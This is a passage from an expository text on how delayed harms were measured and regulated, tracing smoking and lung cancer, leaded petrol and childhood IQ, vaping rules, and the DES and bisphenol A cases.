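The total harm took much longer to measure. In the 1950s, doctors aged 70 to 89 who smoked cigarettes had a death rate only 16% above that of non-smokers. By the 1990s, the rate for smokers of that age was nearly three times that of non-smokers. The men who were old in the 1950s had grown up before cigarettes were common, while the smokers who were old in the 1990s had smoked heavily since their youth. In the twenty-year report, *Mortality in relation to smoking*, Doll and Peto (1976) estimated that between a third and a half of cigarette smokers would die from smoking. In the fifty-year report of the same name, Doll, Peto and colleagues (2004) put the share at about half of the persistent smokers born in the 1900s and two thirds of those born in the 1920s.

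Lung cancer drew attention first because it is so rare among non-smokers, but it accounted for less than half of the extra deaths among smokers. Heart disease, which also kills many non-smokers, accounted for about a quarter.

Tobacco differs from asbestos in that a smoker can undo part of the damage by stopping. Doll and colleagues found that men who stopped at 60, 50, 40 and 30 gained about 3, 6, 9 and 10 years of life respectively, compared with those who kept smoking. The committed harm is therefore smaller than the steady case suggests, and a warning can still save people whose exposure began long ago.

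### Fisher's gene and Cornfield's reply

The statistician R. A. Fisher accepted that smokers got more lung cancer but denied that this proved smoking was the cause. In letters and articles in 1957 and 1958, he proposed that a hereditary trait might make some people more likely both to smoke and to develop the disease. Researchers could not rule this out by experiment, because they could not randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years. As evidence that heredity influenced smoking, Fisher cited data on twins, in which 24% of identical pairs differed distinctly in their smoking habits, compared with 51% of fraternal pairs. He also emphasized the unexpected finding that smokers with lung cancer reported inhaling slightly less often than other smokers.

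Fisher smoked a pipe and advised the tobacco manufacturers for a fee, but his argument deserves an answer whatever his motives. The twin data were evidence that heredity affects smoking, but they gave no evidence that the same genes cause cancer, which his argument also required.

In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues, Wynder among them, showed how strong the trait would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that the trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share p of smokers and a share q of non-smokers have it, the relative risk that researchers observe will be

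(1 + (k − 1)p) ÷ (1 + (k − 1)q)

As k grows, this ratio approaches p/q but never exceeds it. So for the trait to explain why smokers have nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, it must be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need it, and even then the trait would have to cause practically all lung cancer. With k at 100, those shares produce a relative risk of only 8.3. If more than one in nine non-smokers had the trait, it could not explain the result, because more than 100% of smokers would need it.

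On the doctors' figures, the trait would have to be about 25 times as common among people who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day as among non-smokers. It would also have to fade when people gave up smoking and to have spread through the male population within a generation, and no one had found such a trait.

The argument is weaker when the relative risk is small. To explain a relative risk of 1.3, a trait needs to be only 1.3 times as common among the exposed, and many traits are, such as poverty, drinking or living in a city.

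Another critic, Joseph Berkson of the Mayo Clinic, suspected a fault in how the studies recruited people, because smoking seemed to go with extra deaths from so many diseases. About a third of the doctors had not replied, for example, and the sick may have been less likely to reply. But the effect of such selection fades over the years, whereas the gap in death rates between the doctors who smoked and those who did not widened.

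### Hill's nine viewpoints

In 1965 Hill gave an address listing nine things to consider when deciding whether an association is causal. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* traces the address to the dispute about tobacco.

| Viewpoint | What to ask | Cigarettes and lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the relative risk? | About 15 |
| Consistency | Do different methods and places agree? | Hospital and cohort studies in several countries agreed |
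| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one disease? | No, it goes with many |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | The doctors described their habits before they fell ill |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure mean more disease? | The rate rises with each step in cigarettes per day |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Tobacco tar causes tumours on the skin of mice |
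| Coherence | Does it fit the other known facts? | Men took up cigarettes first and fell ill first |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure help? | Former smokers have a much lower risk |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures do similar harm? | Soot and coal tar cause cancer in workers |

Smoking does not meet one of Hill's nine viewpoints, specificity, because it is linked to several diseases. Hill did not think this mattered much, since milk had carried several different infections. He insisted that none of the viewpoints was indispensable or conclusive. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticizes teachers for turning the list into a checklist anyway and largely ignoring what Hill said about policy.

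Hill advised requiring stronger evidence for more burdensome actions. Slight evidence would justify withdrawing a drug for morning sickness, because a doctor could prescribe something else, and fair evidence would justify replacing a suspect oil in a factory. Making people give up cigarettes, or the fats and sugar they liked, would require very strong evidence. Hill added that although all scientific work is incomplete, nobody is free "to postpone the action that it appears to demand at a given time."

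Korteweg (1956) had reached a similar position nine years earlier in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*. Korteweg argued that mathematical proof would never come, so governments should act once the evidence against smoking was strong and other main causes had become highly improbable.

### What the companies did

In 1953 Wynder and Graham reported that painting tobacco tar on the skin of mice for an average of 71 weeks produced cancers in about half of them. That December the heads of the main American tobacco companies met with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that "there is no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, called health a responsibility above every other business consideration,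 and promised money for research through a new industry committee.

In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler, in the federal case United States v. Philip Morris, compared these public statements with the companies' own files. Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, had reviewed the published studies in early 1953 and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three scientists from the British industry toured American laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. A 1969 memorandum at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette company, stated the commercial purpose: "Doubt is our product." Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

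Tobacco companies paid for some good science, but much of their research money went to projects that could not settle whether smoking caused cancer, and the companies could point to each new grant as a sign that the question was still open. Requiring proof before regulating gives producers a reason to do this. If regulators must wait for scientists to agree, a company can delay regulation by keeping up the appearance of a dispute, without showing that its product is safe.

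The companies had an audience willing to believe them. According to Thun, the response was slow partly because most doctors and scientists smoked. Graham gave up smoking in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

### The Surgeon General's report and a weak label

In January 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the evidence included 25 case-control studies with a combined relative risk of 5.4 and seven cohort studies with a combined relative risk of 10.8. The committee rejected two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among the company's workers, who smoked heavily. Neither study recorded who smoked, and both compared the workers with the general population, the same comparison that had made Selikoff's insulation workers look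 healthy in their first years.

The committee called for remedial action, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, soon issued a rule. It would have required every pack and advertisement to carry a warning that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer. Congress replaced it with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. From January 1966 packs had to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", with no mention of cancer or death. The Act barred states from requiring any other health warning on the pack, and it blocked compulsory warnings in advertisements until 1969. The companies therefore got one mild national label instead of a set of stronger ones. (They later cited it in court as proof that they had warned their customers.)

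The cigarette warning label appeared fifteen years after the London and American studies. By then the evidence was far stronger than a regulator usually has, with a relative risk above 10. The main obstacle was no longer scientific.

### Vaping

Electronic cigarettes, or vapes, heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine into an aerosol that the user inhales. They have been common for little more than a decade, which is too short for a disease like lung cancer to appear. Many users have also smoked, so researchers struggle to separate the effects of vaping from those of smoking. Doll and colleagues estimate that after young people take up cigarettes in large numbers, the full effect on national death rates can take more than fifty years to appear. If vapes caused harm at the same pace, a fifteen-year-old who vapes today could be over 65 before researchers could measure the full effect.

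The cause of a harm can be easier to find when the harm appears quickly. Hundreds of Americans fell ill with severe lung injuries in the summer of 2019, and by November investigators had traced most cases to vitamin E acetate, an additive in illicit cannabis vapes.

Regulators rely on surrogate measures for slower diseases. Some show exposure, such as carbon monoxide in the breath, or traces in urine of acrolein (an irritant gas) and NNAL (which the body makes from a tobacco carcinogen). Others, such as lung function, blood pressure and signs of inflammation, can show early damage. The US Food and Drug Administration relied partly on exposure markers when it first authorised an e-cigarette, in October 2021. People who used only that product took in fewer harmful substances than smokers.

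This is good evidence for a smoker who is thinking of switching. It is much weaker for a child who has never smoked and would otherwise breathe clean air, and it can miss a flavouring that is safe to eat but harmful to inhale. Tobacco also shows that surrogate measures can mislead. Smoking machines measured less tar from "low-tar" cigarettes, but smokers drew harder and covered the filter's ventilation holes with their fingers, and these cigarettes remained very dangerous.

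Several governments have acted without waiting for long-term evidence. Belgium, France, New Zealand and the United Kingdom banned disposable vapes in 2025. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026. On 29 October it became illegal to sell nicotine-free vapes or nicotine pouches to anyone under 18, to give vapes away as a promotion, or to sell them from vending machines. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026) estimates that more than 370,000 children vape regularly. The department intends to ban advertising from June 2027 but has not yet decided on flavours and packaging.

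The Act goes further on tobacco itself. From 1 January 2027, shops may never sell it to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. The Maldives brought in a similar ban in November 2025 for people born in 2007 or later.

In *Under-18 sales ban on nicotine products and all vapes* (2026), England's Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, concedes that the long-term harms of vaping in today's children "will only become clear over time". The case for acting now rests partly on what doctors can already observe: nicotine is highly addictive, and some children have had bad reactions to vapes. It also rests on the likelihood that inhaling heated chemicals does lasting damage. Vaping companies reply that tighter rules will send some former smokers back to cigarettes. The government agrees that vaping is less harmful than smoking, so this would damage those people's health. The British rules reduce this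 risk by still allowing adults to buy vapes and local stop-smoking services to supply them.

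## Leaded fuel: measuring exposure and small effects in whole populations

Smokers can say roughly how many cigarettes they smoke, but people don't know how much lead they have breathed in from car exhaust, and by the 1960s almost everyone in the United States had breathed some. Researchers therefore lacked a record of each person's exposure and a large group of unexposed people, both of which had helped settle whether smoking was harmful. They had to measure the lead in people's bodies instead, and for forty years they disagreed about what those measurements meant.

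### The refinery deaths and the 1925 conference

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley and other engineers at General Motors found that adding a little tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which allowed more powerful cars. In October 1922, before the new petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, the director of the division that could have tested the fuel objected that a study might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk, which is a clear example of harm-triggered regulation.

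Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923. Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 men at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel. The manufacturers suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and two weeks later the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought industry, unions and scientists together for a one-day conference.

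The deaths were easy to trace because concentrated tetraethyl lead passes through the skin and lungs and attacks the brain within days, and the victims all worked in one place with one substance. Exhaust spreads lead thinly as dust, which builds up in the body over years. David Edsall of Harvard told the conference that only a few workers who breathe lead dust develop the recognised signs, such as colic or paralysis, while many more have anaemia, stomach trouble or vague ill health, which doctors tend to overlook. Edsall therefore gave no weight to reports that nobody had fallen ill.

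Others gave those reports a lot of weight. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, who also consulted for the company selling the additive, argued that 27 months of sales should have produced some poisonings. But that was too short a time for a slow poison in exhaust to produce many recognisable cases.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, used carbon monoxide levels in New York's air to estimate that a person in heavy traffic would inhale half a milligram of lead a day, half the dose that one authority thought almost certain to cause poisoning. His estimate was too high, since later ones for city dwellers were at least ten times lower. He was more accurate in predicting that conditions would worsen so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

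Cumming could not have banned the fuel anyway. He opened the meeting by explaining that no federal law gave his service authority over such a substance, even if it proved harmful (U.S. Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925).

### The study of 252 men

The conference asked for a committee of seven experts to report by January. The committee's investigators examined 77 drivers and 57 garage workers who used leaded petrol, and 36 drivers and 21 garage workers who did not. They also examined 61 men from factories with heavy lead dust.

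Howell, Chesney and colleagues (1926), in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. They warned that they had studied few people for a short time, and that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body caused chronic disease "of a less obvious character". They asked Congress to fund further research.

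All 252 subjects were working men, so the study provided no evidence about children. *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation*, a document from the same inquiry, acknowledges that injured men might have left their jobs before the doctors arrived, a weakness the study shared with Merewether's survey of asbestos workers. The investigators tried to compensate by asking each man in confidence about rumours of injuries.

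Sales resumed in June 1926. Congress never paid for the follow-up research, and the industry financed it instead. Most of it took place in the Cincinnati laboratory of Robert Kehoe, a doctor whom General Motors hired in 1924 and who became medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive.

### Kehoe's case for leaded petrol

In 1925 Kehoe tested men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody sold leaded petrol, and found lead in their urine and faeces. Several experts at the conference thought he had made a technical mistake, because their own tests found no lead in healthy people. Better methods later confirmed that ordinary Americans carried lead, which made Kehoe's reputation.

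Kehoe then went to a farming district of Mexico with no mines or factories, and again found lead in the food and the people. Later samples of the villagers' blood contained about 20 micrograms (millionths of a gram) of lead per decilitre (a tenth of a litre), which was within the American range. He concluded that lead was a natural part of soil, plants and animals, and that people had always absorbed it.

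He also argued that the body could cope with lead, because healthy volunteers in his experiments excreted about as much as they took in. He had never seen lead poisoning in an untreated patient with less than 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood at the onset of illness, while the average American had about 25. By the 1960s he could also cite repeated surveys since 1927 in which he saw no rise in blood lead.

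If all this was correct, it was reasonable to ask the critics for evidence. Kehoe had promised in 1925 that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard", but he refused to discard a useful product because of opinions. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) quotes J. F. Cole, a defender of leaded petrol, restating this position in 1975. Cole argued that nobody can prove any substance absolutely safe, and that a society demanding such proof would suffer immeasurably.

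Cole was right about absolute proof, but a regulator can ask for less, such as a long study of children. Kehoe had based his threshold on illnesses that a doctor could recognise, so it could not reveal harm without recognisable symptoms. Under his rule, the public would also keep breathing lead until the evidence was gathered, while the companies paid for most of the research that might provide it.

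### Patterson and the missing baseline

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was using lead isotopes to measure the age of the Earth when he found that lead from the air and from his chemicals kept contaminating his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified reagents, and realised that other people's measurements must be contaminated too. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, credits him with changing the vocabulary of the debate. In 1965 Patterson argued that the lead levels Kehoe called "normal" were merely "typical".

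Patterson's *Lead Pollution* estimates how much lead people carried before they began to mine it. Soil contains about 2,000 times as much calcium as lead. Plants take up calcium and largely keep out heavy metals, and animals that eat the plants do the same. Using barium as a guide to how strongly each step excludes such metals, Patterson estimated that calcium would be 12,000 times as abundant as lead in uncontaminated plants and 500,000 times as abundant in uncontaminated mammals. An adult's body contains about a kilogram of calcium, so by this reckoning it should contain about 2 milligrams of lead. Americans typically had 200 to 400 milligrams.

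Patterson estimated natural blood lead at less than 1 microgram per decilitre. Kehoe could view a person with the average level of 25 as being at a third of the poisoning level, but Patterson thought the same person had at least 25 times the natural amount and was probably already suffering harm.

Two kinds of measurement linked the excess to industry. Caltech's *Lead* (October 1965) reports that lead in Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow on a remote Californian mountain had the same mix of isotopes, while prehistoric lead from the nearby ocean floor had a different mix. In northern Greenland, Patterson and his colleagues measured lead in layers of old snow. Lead levels were already 25 times the natural level at the start of the Industrial Revolution and 150 times by about 1940, then tripled in two decades as leaded petrol spread.

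Kehoe's Mexican comparison also looked weaker because the villagers cooked with lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe had known about the glaze but thought that well-used pots released almost no lead. Patterson also objected to the volunteer experiments because Kehoe had measured the lead in his subjects' food but not in the air they breathed. The body excretes about 95% of the lead in food, but about 40% of inhaled lead enters the blood.

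Patterson calculated the natural level of lead in people by analogy, and Kehoe called the result "remarkably naive". Later measurements supported Patterson's estimate. *Bone analysis* reports a median of 0.21 micrograms of lead per gram of dry bone in mummified bodies from Qilakitsoq in Greenland, which would put roughly a milligram in a whole skeleton. *Lead in Archeological Human Bones Reflecting Historical Changes in Lead Production* (Erel, Pinhasi and colleagues, 2021) found that the lead in bones from some 12,000 years of settlement in Italy followed the history of lead production.

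None of this demonstrated harm, since an unnatural level of lead could still be harmless. Patterson inferred harm from the general principle that a poison's effects increase gradually with the dose instead of starting abruptly at a threshold. Testing that required looking for effects in people who seemed well.

### Teeth and test scores

Blood tests were a poor measure of a child's past exposure to lead because they mainly reflect recent weeks. A seven-year-old with ordinary blood lead might have taken in far more at age two. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, measured the lead in milk teeth instead, since the dentine under the enamel stores lead throughout early childhood.

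Needleman and his colleagues collected teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston and compared 58 children from the high end of the range of lead levels with 100 from the low end. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, the high-lead group had at least 27 parts per million of lead in their teeth and the low-lead group had less than 5.1. None of the children had a diagnosis of lead poisoning. In *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979), they reported that the high-lead group did worse on tests of intelligence, speech processing and attention. Their average IQ was about 102, compared with 106.6 in the low-lead group. Teachers, who did not know the results of the tooth tests, also rated the high-lead children as more distractible and less organised. None of 39 other variables explained the differences.

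Two groups of this size would differ by 4.5 points or more by chance alone about 7% of the time, so the IQ gap by itself was modest evidence. The agreement between the tests and the teachers made the evidence stronger. But a comparison made at one time could not show whether the lead exposure or the learning difficulties came first, since a child with learning difficulties may put more paint chips and dirt in their mouth. The researchers also could not rule out differences between families that their variables had missed.

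The psychologist Claire Ernhart pressed this last objection for decades. In 1983 an expert committee advising the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that the 1979 results, as published, neither supported nor refuted the claim that low exposure harmed children. Needleman reanalysed the data, and the agency later accepted the finding. In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, accused him of scientific misconduct. Both had been expert witnesses for lead companies in a pollution case. A hearing board at his university cleared him of misconduct the following year, although investigators found errors in how he had described the study. Needleman argues in *The Case of Deborah Rice* (2008) that researchers who find a risk in a product worth billions should now expect this kind of attack.

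Other researchers could test the finding without his data. *Low-Level Lead Exposure In Childhood Influences Neuropsychological Performance* (1983) describes a study of tooth lead in 193 inner-city Black children, which linked lead to deficits in some abilities but not others. In 1994 Stuart Pocock and colleagues reviewed 26 studies and, according to *Lead Poisoning and Intelligence*, concluded that low exposure may cause a small loss of IQ but that other explanations remained possible.

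The best evidence on timing came from studies that measured children's blood lead from infancy and tested their IQ later. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven of these, covering 1,333 children, and found lower IQ at higher blood lead even below 10 micrograms per decilitre. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that Lanphear's team had chosen the blood measurement with the strongest link to IQ, which might also be the one most distorted by family background. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that the research team, which originally included Ernhart, had agreed on that rule in advance. Researchers cannot entirely dismiss Ernhart's point about family background, because they cannot randomly assign children to lead exposure. But studies in many places have now found the link, using different measures of exposure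 and adjusting for mothers' IQ and the quality of the home.

### What five points of IQ do to a population

*Recent Developments in Low-Level Lead Exposure and Intellectual Impairment in Children* reports on one of these studies, which followed 240 children in Rochester, New York. IQ was 0.46 points lower for each extra microgram per decilitre of lifetime average blood lead. American children averaged 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 and 3.6 about twenty years later. If the slope held over that whole range, the drop would correspond to a difference of about five IQ points. The pooled studies suggest that each extra microgram has less effect at higher levels, which would make the difference nearer four.

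A parent or teacher would not notice a five-point drop in one child's IQ, because a child's score can vary by that much between two sittings of the same test. Suppose that IQ in a population follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 and that the mean falls from 100 to 95. A score of 70 was 2 standard deviations below the old mean and is 1.67 below the new one. The table shows the result for four million children, roughly one year's births in the United States.

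| Score | Share with mean 100 | Share with mean 95 | Children, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 91,000 and 191,000 |
| Below 85 | 15.9% | 25.2% | 635,000 and 1,010,000 |
| Above 130 | 2.3% | 1.0% | 91,000 and 39,000 |

A loss of five IQ points per child puts about 100,000 more children a year below 70, the level often used in diagnosing intellectual disability. Nobody could identify those children, because 91,000 of the 191,000 below 70 would have scored there anyway. The relative risk is 2.1 for scores below 70 and 1.6 for scores below 85, so a court that required a relative risk above 2 would treat the two groups differently, although every child had lost the same five points. A child who scored 112 instead of 117 would have no visible injury to complain of.

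Researchers need about 140 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap in IQ, and about 3,500 for a one-point gap. Studies of that size are manageable, but it was hard to find a comparison group with little lead exposure when nearly every child lived near traffic.

### Blood lead and petrol in the late 1970s

From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. Lead ruins the converters, so owners of these cars had to buy unleaded petrol. The EPA was also limiting the lead content of other petrol, under rules that a court upheld against an industry challenge in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. As a result, the use of lead in petrol fell by about half in the late 1970s.

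A government health survey took blood from about 10,000 Americans between 1976 and 1980. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that average blood lead had fallen by 37% in those four years, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre. Levels fell among men and women, Black and white people, and every age group.

Lead in petrol and lead in blood fell together, but that alone did not prove that one caused the other, and food companies were also starting to remove lead solder from cans. Petrol was the likelier main cause because blood lead also rose and fell with the seasons as petrol use did, and the researchers found no change in laboratory methods that could explain the trend. An experiment in Italy provided a more direct test. In the late 1970s, refiners supplying the Turin region switched to lead with an unusual mix of isotopes, and the change appeared in residents' blood. Petrol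 accounted for about a quarter of the lead in the blood of adults in the city.

The American survey showed that people had less lead in their bodies when petrol contained less lead, though it could not show that anyone's IQ had improved. Studies of children linked lead in the body to lower IQ scores. In 1985 the EPA relied on both the survey and the studies when it ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 by the start of 1986.

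### Why blood lead worked as a surrogate

A blood test for lead is cheap and needs only a small sample, so governments could test thousands of people, including toddlers, and repeat the survey a few years later. At the Rochdale asbestos factory, by contrast, no test of the workers' bodies could have replaced the missing dust records.

Blood lead is also specific to lead exposure. It combines the lead from air, food, water and dust into one number, whereas measurements of street air cover only one of these sources. It does not identify the source, but isotopes can sometimes help. About half of the lead in blood leaves it within roughly a month, so a regulator can see the effect of a new fuel rule within months, while counting lost IQ points takes years and counting cancers takes decades.

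Blood lead falls soon after exposure drops, so a blood test can miss past exposure. Bone keeps lead for decades and can release it again later. A teenager with low blood lead today may have suffered lasting damage as a toddler, which cleaner petrol does not reverse.

Kehoe had been measuring blood lead since the 1930s, so this surrogate for harm was available long before anyone restricted leaded petrol. But he had no natural baseline and no study linking ordinary levels to harm, and could therefore interpret his measurements as reassuring. A surrogate that is easy to measure may not predict the outcome that matters.

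### The damage and the last leaded fuel

Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015, over half the population, had blood lead above 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood. They put the total loss at 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per person and nearly six for people born in the late 1960s. National blood surveys did not begin until 1976, so the researchers had to estimate earlier levels from sales of leaded petrol. The total also depends on the size of lead's effect on IQ, but if the true effect were half as large, the loss would still exceed 400 million points.

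In 2024 the same researchers attributed about 151 million excess mental disorders in the United States to childhood lead exposure. That estimate is less secure, because there is less evidence on lead and mental illness than on lead and IQ. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana of the World Bank estimated in 2023 that children under five worldwide lost 765 million IQ points to lead in 2019, and that lead contributed to 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and strokes that year. Their figures include all sources of lead, such as battery recycling, cookware and what remains from petrol.

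The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a century after the first sale in Ohio. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel in 2026 and are the largest source of lead entering American air. The EPA formally found in October 2023 that these emissions endanger public health. A 2024 law nevertheless requires American airports that sold the fuel in 2022 to keep selling it until the end of 2030, unless they can offer an approved unleaded substitute sooner.

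## Endocrine disruptors: animal experiments and effects on the next generation

Many chemicals that act on hormones leave the body within days and may do their damage before birth. By the time a person falls ill at twenty, the exposure can no longer be measured, whereas Needleman could measure lead in a child's milk tooth years after the child had taken it in. The early evidence about these chemicals has therefore come mostly from animals, and scientists disagree about how well it predicts human disease.

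### Timing as well as dose

Glands release hormones into the blood, and cells with matching receptors respond to them, often at extremely low concentrations. An endocrine disruptor is a chemical that mimics, blocks or otherwise disturbs these hormones. Possible results include breast cancer, diabetes, obesity, infertility and learning disabilities, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021).

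With asbestos and tobacco, total exposure over the years was a reasonable guide to risk. With endocrine disruptors, the timing of exposure also matters, because hormones do different jobs at different ages. In adults they mostly adjust existing organs, which usually recover when the disturbance ends, but in embryos they direct how the organs form. The reproductive organs take shape during a few weeks of early pregnancy, and tissue that forms wrongly then usually stays that way. A dose that leaves the mother unharmed can therefore permanently damage her child, even if her average daily intake is within the safety limit.

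### A drug for miscarriage

In 1938 the British biochemist Charles Dodds and his colleagues synthesised diethylstilbestrol (DES), a cheap oestrogen. *Oestrogenic Endocrine Disruptors in the Placenta and the Fetus* describes it as five times as potent as the body's own oestradiol. Doctors first used it for complaints such as menopausal symptoms. Researchers then noticed that women who miscarried or gave birth early often had low oestrogen and reasoned that a supplement would help. About 5% of pregnant women in the United States took DES in the late 1940s and early 1950s, according to *Vaginal Adenocarcinoma*.

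In 1938, the year DES was first synthesised, the French radiologist Antoine Lacassagne reported that it caused breast cancer in male mice. Doctors could reasonably have discounted this result, since natural oestrogen had the same effect and women had always been exposed to it. Later experiments were harder to dismiss. In 1939 and 1940, R. R. Greene and colleagues at Northwestern University gave oestrogens to pregnant rats, and the young were born with malformed sex organs. These experiments did not predict cancer, but they showed that exposure in the womb could damage the reproductive organs.

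In 1953 William Dieckmann and colleagues at the University of Chicago published a trial of about 1,650 pregnant women, roughly half of whom received DES and the rest a placebo. The drug did not reduce miscarriages or premature births. Its supporters objected that Dieckmann had not limited the trial to women with a history of miscarriage, and doctors kept prescribing it for another 18 years.

Talbot Page's rule weighs the loss from a false alarm against the loss from a missed harm. Here, a false alarm would have deprived patients only of the treatment's benefit, and the trial had found none. Even a small probability of harm was therefore enough to justify stopping the treatment. The rat experiments indicated more than a small probability, so the case for stopping did not depend on knowing about the cancer.

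Between 1966 and 1969 the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and his colleagues at a Boston hospital treated seven women aged 15 to 22 for adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer of the gland cells. Before 1966 the hospital had never recorded a vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. According to The Pump Handle, one patient mentioned that her mother had taken DES, and the doctors began asking the others whether their mothers had taken it too.

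*Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, an encyclopedia article about the resulting 1971 study, describes how Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer added an eighth patient from elsewhere and matched each patient with four healthy women born in the same hospital within five days of her. They asked all the mothers about drugs, bleeding, smoking, X-rays and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, compared with none of the 32 healthy women's mothers. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance of all seven users being patients' mothers would be about one in 2.3 million.

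Chance was therefore not a serious explanation, but the troubled pregnancies might have caused the cancer instead of the drug. Bleeding and earlier miscarriages, the reasons doctors prescribed DES, were also more common among the patients' mothers. Doctors had seen many troubled pregnancies before DES, however, and almost no such cancers in young women. *The effects in the human of diethylstilbestrol (DES) use during pregnancy* (1987) adds that the number of cases followed the drug's sales. The Chicago trial had given out DES without regard to the mother's history, and researchers who later examined the daughters found abnormal vaginal tissue far more often in the DES group.

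Later in 1971, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned doctors against using DES in pregnancy. Some European countries allowed this use until the early 1980s.

### Why anyone noticed

The cancer was so rare in young women that seven cases in one hospital stood out. Mothers remembered taking the drug, or their doctors had a record of it. The relative risk was also very high. Herbst (1972) obtained pregnancy histories for the mothers of 66 patients. Of these mothers, 49 had taken DES or a related drug, nine had taken something unidentified, and eight had taken nothing. If 5% of all mothers took DES, the method that gave a relative risk of 14 for the London smokers gives about 55 here, or 116 if the nine uncertain cases are left out.

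The dose and length of treatment varied widely among these mothers, but *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) links their daughters' cancer to exposure in the first 16 weeks of pregnancy. In those weeks DES prevents the vaginal lining from developing normally and leaves behind glands that should disappear. Most patients fell ill between the ages of 14 and 22, so an American girl exposed before birth in the last year DES was prescribed would not have passed that age range until the early 1990s.

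The risk to each daughter was small, about one in 1,000 by the 1987 estimate, or one in 750 according to *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*. Herbst's team checked another Boston hospital, which had treated 675 women with DES, and found one case. So low a count is unsurprising, since a risk of one in 1,000 would produce about 0.3 cases among some 340 daughters. Even a careful follow-up of that hospital's patients could easily have found no cases, and the drug would have appeared safe.

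Suppose instead that DES had caused breast cancer in one extra daughter per 1,000. About one American woman in eight develops the disease in her lifetime, so the rate would rise from 12.5% to 12.6%, a relative risk of 1.008. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need to follow about 1.7 million women in each group for life. An estimated two to four million mothers took DES, which means one to two million daughters, so the study would need nearly all of them even at the higher estimate. Doctors would also have had no reason to ask a sixty-year-old breast cancer patient what her mother took during pregnancy.

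DES also caused more common problems. Because of the rare cancer, researchers knew which women to follow, and they found higher rates of infertility, miscarriage and premature birth among the daughters, along with a slightly higher risk of breast cancer. Without the cancer, these harms would probably have gone unexplained. Half a century after the warning, White, Weir and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, compared the DES generation, born between 1947 and 1971, with women born earlier and again found higher rates of the cancer in the DES generation.

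### Bisphenol A and the shape of the curve

Dodds had shown in 1936 that another chemical, bisphenol A (BPA), was a weak oestrogen. It never became a medicine, but manufacturers later used it to make hard polycarbonate plastic and the epoxy resins that line food cans. Small amounts pass into food. *Advancing human health risk assessment* reports that 93% of Americans aged six and over have detectable BPA in their urine.

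BPA has none of the features that exposed the harm from DES. No rare disease is characteristic of BPA exposure, nobody has a record of their exposure as a fetus or a child, and there is hardly anyone unexposed to compare. The body clears BPA within hours, so a urine sample mainly reflects the previous day's meals. Researchers therefore rely on animal experiments, and they disagree about how to interpret them.

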